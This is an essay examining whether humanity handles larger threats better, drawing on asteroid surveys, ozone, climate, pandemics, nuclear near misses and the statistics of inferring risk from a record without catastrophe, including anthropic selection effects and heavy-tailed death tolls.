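Many people expected an imminent attack during the Cuban missile crisis, but nobody did during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, although those also came at tense moments. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had told Moscow what the signals meant, but the message apparently never reached the crew. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later said that the captain thought war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, until other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him. Other veterans doubt that the captain came so close to firing it. If he had fired, the result would have been both an accident, by Shah's definition, and a product of the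 conflict.

Governments have been fairly good at removing hazards that gave them no advantage, such as weapons that might explode in a fire, but much slower to remove hazards that also frighten an enemy. SIPRI estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are still on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Taking the missiles off alert would give leaders more time to recognise a false alarm, but each side fears that the other could then destroy its missiles before it could launch them.

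## How threats of different sizes have been handled

Governments that own nuclear weapons gain something from the danger, whereas nobody gains from an asteroid impact. This makes the nuclear record hard to use as a test of whether humanity handles higher-stakes problems better. People have had decades of warning about the ozone layer, climate change and pandemics, with very different results. For each threat, the questions are how much harm was possible, who would have suffered it, what prevention cost, what people did, and how much danger remained.

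### Asteroids above and below a kilometre

Asteroids are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same astronomers search for large and small ones with much the same telescopes. An impact by an asteroid more than 1 km wide could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests worldwide. An impact by one 140 m wide could devastate a region, and nobody knows in advance which one.

According to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), astronomers had found 874 near-Earth asteroids over 1 km, with about 50 left to find, and 11,373 over 140 m, with about 14,000 left. That is about 95% of those over 1 km and 45% of those over 140 m. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (Hadjara, Pomazan and colleagues, 2026) gives similar figures and adds that astronomers have found only about 10% of objects between 45 and 140 m. The totals are estimates, and *The Debiased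 Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (2024) assumes more undiscovered objects, which lowers the shares found to 88% for those over 1 km and 36 to 39% for those over 140 m.

Once astronomers have found an asteroid and worked out that it will miss the Earth, it no longer adds to the risk of a surprise impact. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) gives reasons to think that the undiscovered objects have orbits much like the known ones. If so, NASA's count implies that the search has cut the risk of an unforeseen impact by a factor of about 18 for objects over 1 km, and by a factor of less than two for objects over 140 m.

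People deliberately searched for the largest objects first. *The Spaceguard Survey*, a 1992 NASA report, concluded that objects over 1 km posed the greatest risk, and astronomers then knew of fewer than 10% of them. A congressional committee asked NASA in 1994 to catalogue these objects within ten years, and NASA set up an office for the work in 1998. In 2005, Congress ordered a search for 90% of objects over 140 m, with a deadline of 2020.

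It made sense to start with the largest near-Earth objects. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) gives an average of one impact every million years for objects over 1 km and one every 5,000 years for those over 140 m. If an impact by an object over 1 km killed a quarter of humanity, that would average about 2,000 deaths a year. The more frequent impacts would have to kill 10 million people each to match that, and most would hit the sea or thinly populated land.

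But large asteroids are also much easier to see. An object 1 km across reflects about 50 times as much sunlight as an equally dark one of 140 m. Hadjara and colleagues estimate very roughly that an infrared telescope could first detect the larger one at half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and the smaller one at a tenth of that distance. Astronomers would have found the biggest ones first even if they hadn't cared about size. The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* calls it "providential" that a simple survey deals with the greatest hazard first.

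A simulation gives some idea of how much of the gap in detection between large and small asteroids is due to visibility. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile surveys the sky for many purposes besides finding asteroids. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) estimates that in ten years it would find, on its own, 91% of near-Earth objects over 1 km and 72% of those over 140 m, a gap of 19 percentage points compared with about 50 today. Weaker telescopes would have left a wider gap however astronomers had used them, so the difference between the two gaps doesn't measure people's priorities. Priorities mattered mainly through the decision to rely on weaker telescopes for so long.

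NASA's spending on the asteroid threat has not been proportional to the stakes. It spent only about $4 million a year on the search from 2002 to 2009, when it was mostly looking for the largest objects. Congress provided no money for its 2005 order. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) points out that for five years the search cost less than travel for NASA headquarters staff. The budget rose to $20 million in 2012 and $40 million in 2014. By 2019 NASA was spending about $150 million a year on planetary defence, including a mission to test whether a spacecraft could knock an asteroid off course.

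Dreier argues that the case for the search was no stronger in 2010 than in 2005, but by 2010 NASA planned to send astronauts to an asteroid and needed to find a suitable one. Funding for the test mission began when the Maryland laboratory that would run it had little other planetary work in prospect. The meteor that injured more than 1,000 people in Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013 probably had little to do with the next funding increase, because the White House had already settled its budget request.

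NASA missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) describes a new space telescope, NEO Surveyor, which will cost $1.6 billion and should launch by June 2028. Its goal is to reach 90% within 12 years, so NASA may not get there until about 2040. Congress gave the telescope $300 million for 2026, more than the White House had requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. NASA has spent far more on the smaller danger because the smaller objects are much harder to find.

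This record partly supports the claim that humanity handles higher-stakes problems better, because experts worked out which objects mattered most and governments dealt with those first. It is much weaker evidence about how hard people will try, because nobody had to give up a profitable activity and one country could do most of the work for less than the price of a fighter jet each year. Preparations for an actual impact are limited. NASA's test mission shifted an asteroid's orbit in 2022, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that no system is ready to deflect one that threatens a city. The office in charge of planetary defence had one full-time civil servant in May 2025.

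### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the Sun's ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production. In 1990 they agreed to end production and to help poorer countries pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

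A NASA team later simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. That would have caused many more skin cancers and damaged crops, though nobody has shown that it would have killed a significant fraction of humanity. Governments have phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty controls. A 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

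The Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-depleting chemicals, was also expected to bring the United States far more than it cost. Official American estimates from the 1980s, cited by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, put the cost to the country at $21 billion and the benefit at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing more than 5 million skin cancer deaths by 2165. The estimated gain was about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. The Senate never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first treaty to set binding limits on greenhouse gases, which by Sunstein's figures would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits.

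### Climate change

Climate change could do more harm than a damaged ozone layer, and people have handled it less well. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but global emissions have risen by about half since then. Much of the harm would fall on people in poor countries and people not yet born, who have little influence over the governments of the countries that produce most of the emissions.

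The outlook has still improved. When governments reached the Paris Agreement in 2015, the UN Environment Programme expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. In its 2025 *Emissions Gap Report*, it expected 2.8°C under existing policies and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept all their pledges. A year earlier, those figures were 3.1°C and 2.6 to 2.8°C. About 0.1°C of the improvement since then came from changes in method, and the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement was expected to cancel another 0.1°C.

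Emissions reached a record 57.7 billion tonnes in 2024, up 2.3% in a year. If countries kept their pledges, emissions in 2035 would be about 15% below the 2019 level, but limiting warming to 2°C requires a cut of about 35%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also now expects several kinds of serious damage at lower temperatures than it did in 2014, so less warming does not reduce the expected harm as much as it would have seemed to then.

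An optimist can point out that governments and companies have made the worst climate projections much less likely, partly by making solar power about 90% cheaper since 2010. A pessimist can reply that they had several decades of clear warning and are still adding to the problem. Cheap solar power also owes a lot to subsidies in Germany and to Chinese industrial policy, which had other aims besides protecting the climate.

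### Pandemics before and after Covid

Experts gave plenty of warning before Covid. In 2016 a commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine recommended spending an extra $4.5 billion a year worldwide to prepare for epidemics, about 65 cents per person. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO), warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. Governments had not made most of the recommended investments when the new virus appeared three months later.

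The Covid pandemic killed at least 7 million people, but once it had begun, people made an enormous effort to limit it. Companies had effective vaccines within a year, and an Imperial College London study estimated that these prevented 14.4 million deaths from Covid in their first year of use. People failed mostly at preparing and responding early, when action would have cost the least.

Preparedness since then has been mixed. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Under it, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of them as donations. Negotiators left the hardest question, how countries would share samples of dangerous germs and the benefits of research on them, to a separate annex. No country could sign until members had adopted the annex,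 and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries have ratified it. The United States took no part in the vote and left the WHO in January 2026. It had also cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type developed fastest against Covid.

In the comments under Buck Shlegeris's post, Shah called an expert survey "some evidence against my position". The survey appears to be one by SoGive, an organisation that analyses charities, which interviewed people at four research and policy organisations between June and August 2020. SoGive had expected donors to rush into the field, laboratories to become safer and governments to prepare better. But its interviewees reported little new money for preventing the worst biological disasters, and they had "remarkably little optimism" about governments.

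Catherine Rhodes of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gave about a 20% chance that the world would handle the next pandemic better, and thought the opportunity for change might last three to five years. Megan Palmer of Stanford expected governments to learn, but to focus too narrowly on preparing for another disease like Covid. Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was more hopeful, and noted that Asian countries seemed better prepared because of earlier outbreaks. Three of the four organisations said Covid might show would-be attackers how much disruption a germ can cause.

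Shah paid most attention to what the interviewees said about natural pandemics. He regarded Covid as a *warning shot* (a smaller harmful event that shows people a larger danger is real) for natural diseases, but not necessarily for deliberate attacks. Four interviews in the middle of a crisis are weak evidence, and SoGive thought its interviewees might be too gloomy about how quickly governments would forget. Later events fit their pessimism fairly well. Governments reached an agreement, but it took five years, and the country with the largest biomedical industry stayed out.

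### Sleepwalk bias

People who forecast disasters may leave out what others will do to prevent them, a tendency Stefan Schubert called *sleepwalk bias* in 2016. His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to prevent a revolution, and predictions that resources would run out. If the bias is common among people who worry about existential risk, their estimates of that risk are probably too high.

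Schubert suggests two causes: extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction, in his sense, is what someone would bet on after considering everything, including how other people will react. A warning is what they think will happen unless somebody acts. "This city will flood by 2050" may be a fair warning but a bad prediction if the city is likely to build a barrier.

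Forecasters have a reason to present warnings as predictions. People know that somebody usually acts on a danger, so a warning may not move them, but a confident prediction of disaster might. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that this is why some climate scientists sound more alarmed in the media than in their papers. If they allowed for future cuts in emissions, they might weaken the alarm that leads to those cuts.

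A forecast that changes behaviour can still be accurate. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 40% if nobody worries about it, and falls to 0.4 × (1 − p) when experts announce a probability of p. Announcing 40% would make the true chance 24%, and announcing 10% would make it 36%, but announcing about 29% would make it about 29%. One reader of that essay pointed out that at least one such figure must exist whenever the true chance changes smoothly with the announced one. The essay's solution is to give two forecasts, one for if people respond and one for if they don't. Christiano did this when he estimated the chance of an AI takeover both with and without efforts to prevent it.

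Schubert claimed less than some of his readers thought. He accepted that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, and that other, stronger considerations might make forecasts too optimistic overall. People who study existential risk have thought about these questions a lot, so they may have overcome the bias or even overcorrected for it. He thought it would be dangerous to relax, because optimistic forecasts can be self-defeating too. He also thought sleepwalking is more likely when people can't see a disaster coming in time, or can't do much about it once they have.

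The main objection is that anyone can make a list of averted disasters afterwards. One reader replied with unheeded warnings, including those about the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries, and thought that testing for bias in such lists would take a representative sample of past warnings, which is hard to collect. Another doubted that the end of the Cold War counted as seeing a disaster coming and avoiding it, since the Soviet Union's collapse surprised nearly everyone. Some averted disasters may never have been likely. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars to stop computers from failing at the start of 2000, and very little went wrong, but countries that had done much less also had few problems.

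### A larger sample of warnings

The best-known collection of such cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. It contains more than 30 studies of dangers such as asbestos, leaded petrol, overfishing and mad cow disease, and examines when someone first gave a credible warning, when governments acted, and what losses the delay caused.

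The delays were often long. A British factory inspector described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, and the European Union agreed to a full ban in 1999. By one estimate in the first volume, the Netherlands would have avoided about 34,000 deaths and illnesses and €19 billion in costs if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. Governments took 13 years to get from the first warning about the ozone layer to a treaty.

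The agency chose most of its cases because governments had acted late, so the collection can't show how often they act in time. To find out how often people raise the alarm about nothing, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms for the second volume. They found only four in which regulators had clearly acted against a danger that did not exist. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists were still arguing about it, or no regulator had acted. Hansen and Tickner favour precaution, and a less sympathetic judge might have found more than four. But even if the number were much higher, it would be hard to dismiss most of these warnings as hysteria.

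In 1976 American officials feared that a new swine flu would be as deadly as the influenza of 1918. The size of the possible disaster made the government act quickly on weak evidence, and it vaccinated more than 40 million people within a few months. The epidemic never came, and some of those vaccinated developed a paralysing illness.

The collection is less useful for comparing responses to different stakes, because nearly all its dangers were far below Shah's threshold. Governments responded much faster to the threat to the ozone layer than to asbestos, which fits the optimistic view that humanity handles higher-stakes problems better. But asbestos causes cancer only after decades and had an industry to defend it, which could also explain the slower response.

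### Paying more than necessary

In 2023 a LessWrong commenter argued that Covid and climate change, two cases that optimists like to cite, were easy problems that became expensive because people were irrational and failed to coordinate. According to the commenter, an early lockdown in China, with border closures and contact tracing, might have stopped Covid, and a stockpile of reusable respirators would have made most later lockdowns unnecessary. The commenter also argued that countries could have avoided much of climate change by continuing to build nuclear power stations and switching to electric cars.

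The commenter concluded that humanity tends to suffer at least 10 to 100 times as much cost and damage from large risks as necessary. That may be tolerable when the necessary damage is tiny. But if even the best response to AI would lose 1% of the future's expected value, the actual response might lose from 10% to all of it.

Another commenter objected that nobody can measure what a perfect response would have cost. The exact multiple can't be measured, but some of the examples are still fairly convincing. If a respirator costs $30 and has to be replaced every ten years, keeping one for every American would cost about $100 billion over a century. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so if there is one such pandemic a century, the stockpile would pay for itself by preventing 1% of the damage. Preparing was harder than it looks in hindsight, because governments would also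 have had to prepare for other diseases that never arrived. Nuclear power is a weaker example, since new reactors in Europe and the United States have often cost far more than planned.

The multiple also varies widely. According to the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro, the survey proposed in the 1992 asteroid report was expected to cost $300 million. NASA spent about a tenth of that in the eight years when it was mainly looking for large objects, although the US Air Force also lent telescopes. The ozone treaty cost far less than the damage it prevented.

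A multiple of 10 to 100 is about what the effort model predicts when 10 to 100 equal countries each look after their own interests. This is compatible with the claim that humanity handles higher-stakes problems better, because people could take more care as the stakes rose and still leave the danger 100 times as likely as it needed to be. The objection is therefore to the hope that their care will be enough.

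### Stakes, substitutes, losers and feedback

Several other things vary along with the stakes in these cases. Prevention may be cheap because a good substitute or a simple technique exists. The costs of acting may fall heavily on a few companies or countries, giving them a strong reason to resist. People may also get quick feedback from early damage or a visible measure of progress.

| Threat | Possible harm | Cheap way to prevent it | Strong opponents | Quick feedback | Result |
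|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids over 1 km | Global famine | Yes | None | Yes, a growing catalogue | About 95% found |
| Asteroids over 140 m | Mostly regional | Less so | None | Yes, a growing catalogue | About 45% found |
| Ozone loss | Millions of cancers, damaged crops | Yes | Few after 1986 | Yes, the Antarctic hole | Recovering |
| Climate change | Severe worldwide damage, possibly much worse | Partly, and only recently | Many | Slow | 2.8°C expected under existing policies |
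| Pandemics | Tens of millions of deaths or more | Yes | Few | Only after recent outbreaks | Poor before Covid, mixed since |

People haven't consistently handled the larger threats in the first column better. Pandemics and climate change could each do more harm than ozone loss, and people have handled both less well. But five cases are too few to distinguish between four explanations, so comparisons within a single problem are more informative.

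Governments have made faster progress on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a small part of climate change, than on coal and oil, even though the same governments were dealing with the same danger. HFCs, which many companies adopted when they gave up CFCs, don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments added them to the ozone treaty, a step that could prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. A fairly small number of producers make HFCs, and the largest could sell the replacements. DuPont, the biggest maker of CFCs in the 1980s, had been in a similar position, since CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. Coal and oil companies have much more to lose, and fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy.

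One commenter under Shlegeris's post thought that tragedies of the commons happen because a few people get most of the benefit from a harmful activity while everyone shares the damage, not because people misjudge the risk. Another disagreed, arguing that people are very good at coordinating but give too little weight to existential risks. The HFC agreement supports the first explanation, at least for climate change, because governments understood warming from HFCs no better than warming from coal.

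Pandemics fit the second explanation better. Stockpiles and disease surveillance were cheap, and few companies had a reason to oppose them, but governments neglected them anyway. One rich country can also find asteroids on everyone's behalf, while preparing for a pandemic is harder to do alone because a disease can spread from whichever country is slowest to notice it.

Recent experience seems to have made a large difference to how well countries handled Covid. In 2015 South Korea had an outbreak of MERS, a relative of Covid. It killed 38 people and led the government to change its laws so that laboratories could get new tests approved quickly in an emergency. In 2020 fewer than 1,000 South Koreans died of Covid, while about 350,000 Americans did, about 60 times as many per person. A few months before the pandemic, an international index had ranked the United States first for preparedness.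 South Korea also has borders that are easier to control, and its people were more willing to wear masks. But both countries faced the same virus, so the stakes cannot explain the difference. Recent deaths at home, though only 38, apparently led to better preparation than forecasts of 50 to 80 million deaths worldwide.

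## What the absence of a catastrophe so far can show

No accident since 1945 has killed a large share of humanity, although several governments have owned weapons that might have done so. In the comments under Buck Shlegeris's post, Shah treats this as evidence that some filter makes really bad failures unlikely, since otherwise at least one would probably have happened by now. He doesn't claim to know what the filter is. When Shlegeris says he knows of no reason why a bioweapons accident couldn't be far worse than any so far, Shah answers that a reason may exist even if people don't know it.

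It is reasonable to infer from a track record that something works before knowing how. For about 70 years, doctors had good evidence that aspirin relieves pain but didn't know how it works. But they had millions of patients to learn from, and the record of very dangerous technologies is short. The filter also supports the claim that humanity handles higher-stakes problems better only if it consists of people taking more care, rather than luck about which germs have leaked so far.

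### Bets on conduct and bets on outcomes

Shlegeris admits that he would have lost a bet made in 1945 on whether anyone would fire a nuclear weapon in the next fifty years, since he might have given a 30% chance that nobody would. But he also wants to count bets on how people behaved, such as whether someone would build a doomsday machine. He thinks he would have given many reckless acts about a 30% chance when an optimist would have given them about 5%, and he considers the optimist's mistake much worse than his own.

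The usual way to compare two forecasters is by the probabilities they gave to what happened. Suppose the optimist gave 90% to nobody using nuclear weapons. That outcome then favours the optimist by three to one. Each reckless act that happened favours Shlegeris by six to one (30% against 5%), so one such act more than offsets the nuclear result. The optimist gains slightly, by 95% to 70%, for each reckless act that did not happen. Over a long list of possible reckless acts, Shlegeris comes out ahead if more than about one in seven happened.

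The standard is harder for him to meet than the calculation suggests. One reckless government can produce a dozen reckless acts, so they don't count as a dozen separate successes. Nobody wrote the list in 1945 either, so it is easy to fill it with things we now know happened. David Manheim suggested a yearly bet on whether states would agree on any measure to reduce the danger. He thought Shlegeris would win in many years by betting against agreement, but not often enough to profit at the odds Shlegeris seemed willing to offer. The imagined optimist adds, and Shlegeris concedes, that pessimists of the time, such as the philosopher Bertrand Russell, seem to have given the actual outcome a very small chance, far below 30%.

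The optimist also claims, too strongly, that only the bet on nuclear use is clearly connected to what they both care about. The commenter Vaniver compared the question to judging whether a poker player who won last week was skilful or lucky. The way they played each hand helps to show which. But reckless conduct matters to a forecast of catastrophe only because it might cause one. If people have been as reckless as Shlegeris thinks for 81 years without causing a catastrophe, either they were lucky or this kind of recklessness is less dangerous than it looks. Choosing between these explanations requires some idea of how much luck it would have taken.

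### Counting the trials

Surgeons have a similar problem when they report that none of their patients died. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind them that a complication nobody has seen in n operations could still have a probability as high as 3/n. If the chance of an event is p each time, the chance of n trials without it is

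(1 − p)ⁿ

If each of n independent trials has probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of seeing no catastrophes falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, provided that n is more than about 30. If p were any higher, a record with no catastrophes would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on p.

For the 81 years since 1945, the upper bound is 3.7% a year. The actual risk could be far lower, but if it were above 3.7%, 81 years without a catastrophe would be very surprising.

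| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |

The absence of a catastrophe since 1945 is evidence that the risk is low, but not strong evidence. A yearly risk of 1% would be dangerously high over a few generations, yet a world with that risk would have a 44% chance of getting through 81 years unharmed. A yearly risk of 0.1% would make that outcome about twice as likely. Someone who thought these two rates equally plausible in 1945 should now give the lower one a probability of about 68%.

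The higher the threshold for a catastrophe, the fewer years count as trials. Nobody could have killed a tenth of humanity with the few bombs that existed in 1945. If the arsenals became large enough around 1960, there have been about 66 trials, and the bound on the yearly risk rises to 4.5%. There may have been no trials for extinction, since it is doubtful that any existing weapon could kill everyone. The count also starts again with each new technology, and ten years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly risks above 26%. There are far more trials for natural dangers, because *Homo sapiens* has survived asteroids and volcanoes for about 200,000 years. That puts the bound on natural extinction at roughly one in 67,000 a year.

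Counting near misses instead of years barely changes the bound on the yearly risk. Suppose 20 incidents might have led to nuclear war. Since none did, the upper bound on the chance of war from each is about 14%. The more near misses historians find, the less dangerous each one appears, which is part of what the optimist means when he says that things always seem to go okay in the end. But more incidents also mean more chances for a disaster. Twenty incidents in 81 years, at 14% each, give a yearly bound of about 3.4%, almost the same as before.

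People who study war have argued for years about how much a period without major wars can prove. Wars fall outside Shah's claim, which excludes conflicts, but their records are much better than those of technological accidents. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, examined 565 conflicts from the last 2,000 years. Those that killed at least 500,000 people began about 24 years apart on average. The average gap was 93 years for conflicts that killed at least 5 million and 346 years for those that killed at least 50 million. Sixty years without a conflict that kills at least 5 million people is therefore quite ordinary.

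Simulations in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) also indicate that the relatively peaceful pattern since the Second World War would have to last about another century before anyone could distinguish it from luck. Even with no large wars at all, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. Aaron Clauset, who ran the simulations, says in Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* that a model with information about who fights and why might shorten it. Some researchers think they can already see a change, and *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites studies that place it around 1950 or 1965.

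People have declared success too early before. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of prediction methods, quotes the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who wrote in the 1850s that wars were clearly becoming less frequent. His evidence included nearly forty years of peace before the Crimean War, but both world wars followed within a century of his writing.

### Who is left to look

Vaniver also objected to Shah's filter on the grounds that if a disaster had killed almost everyone, the people discussing it in 2020 would probably not have been alive to do so. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because only survivors can look at the record, and they will always find that they survived, however dangerous their past was. Commenter Rafael Harth suggested that there are many parallel worlds, that people used nuclear weapons in most of them, and that those worlds now have fewer people to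 notice. Shlegeris replied that a nuclear war would probably have left many survivors, so he still had to explain why he wasn't one of them.

How much the effect matters depends on how people should reason about their own existence, and philosophers disagree about this. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), the pick is from all the people who might have existed, so your existence is evidence for theories on which more people exist.

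Lukas Finnveden worked through an example in the same thread. Suppose you start with equal confidence that humanity is competent and that it is not, and that the outcomes of some danger have these chances:

| Outcome | If humanity is competent | If it is less competent |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone survives | 70% | 10% |
| Only 5% survive | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone dies | 10% | 70% |

You then find yourself in a world where everyone survived. Under ordinary updating, this is seven times as likely if humanity is competent as if it isn't, so your confidence that humanity is competent should rise from 50% to 87.5%. SIA gives the same result.

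Finnveden applies SSA by supposing that there are many worlds, with each outcome occurring in proportion to its probability, and by counting only people alive in the current year. If humanity is competent, the share of living people who find that everyone survived is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05), or 98.6%. If it is less competent, the share is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05), or 90.9%. Nearly all living people see that no catastrophe has happened in either case, so confidence in human competence rises only to about 52%.

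The SSA answer is sensitive, though, to the choice of reference class, meaning the set of people you might have been. If this includes everyone who has ever lived, roughly 14 people for each one alive now, the answer becomes 87%. Finnveden sees this arbitrariness as a reason to distrust SSA. Another commenter, Pongo, objected to treating all the outcomes as real. If only one of them happens, SSA gives 70%. SIA is awkward too, because it favours any theory with vastly more people in it before anyone has looked for evidence.

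Shah's reply to Vaniver avoids most of this dispute. He pointed out that no human-made danger had killed even 10% of humanity, and a disaster of that size would leave 90% of people alive to notice it. If a competent humanity would avoid such a disaster with 90% probability and a less competent one with 30%, ordinary updating raises confidence in competence from 50% to 75%. Under Finnveden's version of SSA, the shares of observers who see no disaster are 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9) and 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9), and confidence rises to 74%.

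Keeping the same chances of avoiding the disaster but making it deadlier changes the result a great deal.

| Share of humanity the disaster would kill | Confidence in competence under SSA | Under ordinary updating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 75% |
| 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 90% | 55% | 75% |
| 99% | 51% | 75% |
| 100% | 50% | 75% |

How much we can learn from having survived so far therefore depends on the threshold for "very bad". If it means the death of a tenth of humanity, the absence of such a catastrophe counts almost fully as evidence whichever rule is right, but if it means extinction, the absence may not be evidence at all. Shah accepts that his position is considerably weaker if most dangers would kill either very few people or everyone.

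Daniel Kokotajlo suggested a stranger way the effect could apply to disasters with many survivors. Perhaps most people with experiences like ours live in computer simulations, and whoever runs these has little interest in societies ravaged by nuclear war. A history without nuclear war would then be unsurprising even if such wars were common. But he tentatively concluded that this shouldn't change anyone's plans, because people outside simulations have far more influence over the future, and most of the people outside simulations who see no nuclear war in their history live in worlds where it is rare.

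### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom made the best-known attempt to measure this distortion in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). They imagine that a gigantic volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a million years, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Half of all possible histories contain no eruption, and another 5% contain an eruption with survivors. People alive to look back therefore find an eruption in their past in only 5 cases out of 55, or one in 11, although the true chance is 5.5 times as high.

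This factor is larger for deadlier events. For events that would certainly wipe out humanity, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They mainly discuss natural dangers whose evidence comes from the Earth's own past. Astronomers who count asteroids through telescopes largely avoid the problem, because their count doesn't depend on whether an asteroid has hit the Earth.

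Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning ignores the evidence that humanity's survival itself provides. Suppose the record covers 11 periods of a million years and shows one eruption, which people survived, and the chance of an eruption in each period is either one in two or one in 11. Given that humanity survived, the record is about four times as likely if the chance is one in two, because survivors tend to have had unusually quiet pasts. This effect is called the anthropic shadow. But humanity was about 280 times as likely to survive all 11 periods if the chance was one in 11. Together, the record and humanity's survival favour the lower chance by about 72 to one, exactly as they would if eruptions had posed no threat to human survival.

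Thomas compares the mistake to ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a medical test. Similarly, if a researcher studying centenarians seeks out people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, their age is no evidence that the diet prolongs life. It would be strong evidence if the researcher had picked people on the diet at random when they were young and all of them had reached 100. Thomas thinks humanity's long survival is more like the second case.

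Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth's record and whose existence never depended on what happened there. Jill can clearly treat the absence of fatal eruptions as evidence that they are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts. The only difference is that he is Jack and she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why this should be evidence about volcanoes for either of them.

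This is convincing if people should match their expectations to known chances in the ordinary way, even when those chances affect how many people exist. Thomas acknowledges that this assumption is controversial, and someone committed to SSA could reject it. For nuclear war, the disagreement may make little practical difference. Finnveden recalled that Anders Sandberg, one of the three who proposed the shadow, had said in a podcast that selection effects change the estimated risk by less than a factor of two. If Thomas is right, Shah's 81 years count fully as evidence, but they still can't rule out a yearly risk of 1%.

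### When the worst is still to come

A clean record is also less reassuring when disasters vary enormously in size. Death tolls are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few extreme events account for most of the total, and the next one may dwarf all the others. Heights vary much less, so the tallest of a thousand adults gives you a good idea of how tall people can be. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives the median war between states since 1823 as 7,900 battle deaths. The Second World War had 16.6 million, over 2,000 times as many.

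Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, found a similar pattern in 72 epidemics since 429 BC. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but the average was 4.9 million. To estimate how bad epidemics could be, they fitted a power law to the largest ones. In a power law, the chance that a death toll exceeds x falls in proportion to

x^(−1/ξ)

where a larger ξ means a heavier tail. Their estimate of ξ was 1.62, so an epidemic ten times as deadly is only about four times as rare. Taken literally, this would make the average death toll infinite, so they capped it at the population of the world. Epidemics above 200,000 deaths then have a true average of about 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the record. The difference comes from disasters that the pattern allows but that have not happened yet. For wars, the same method gave a true average two to three times the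 recorded one.

These estimates depend on the choice of curve. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) showed that a log-normal distribution, whose average is finite without any cap, fits the epidemics equally well. A power law adequately describes the 21 epidemics with more than 350,000 deaths, but the log-normal fits better once smaller ones are included. The log-normal also gives a lower probability to the most extreme events. With either curve, though, the deadliest event so far is a poor guide to the deadliest possible one.

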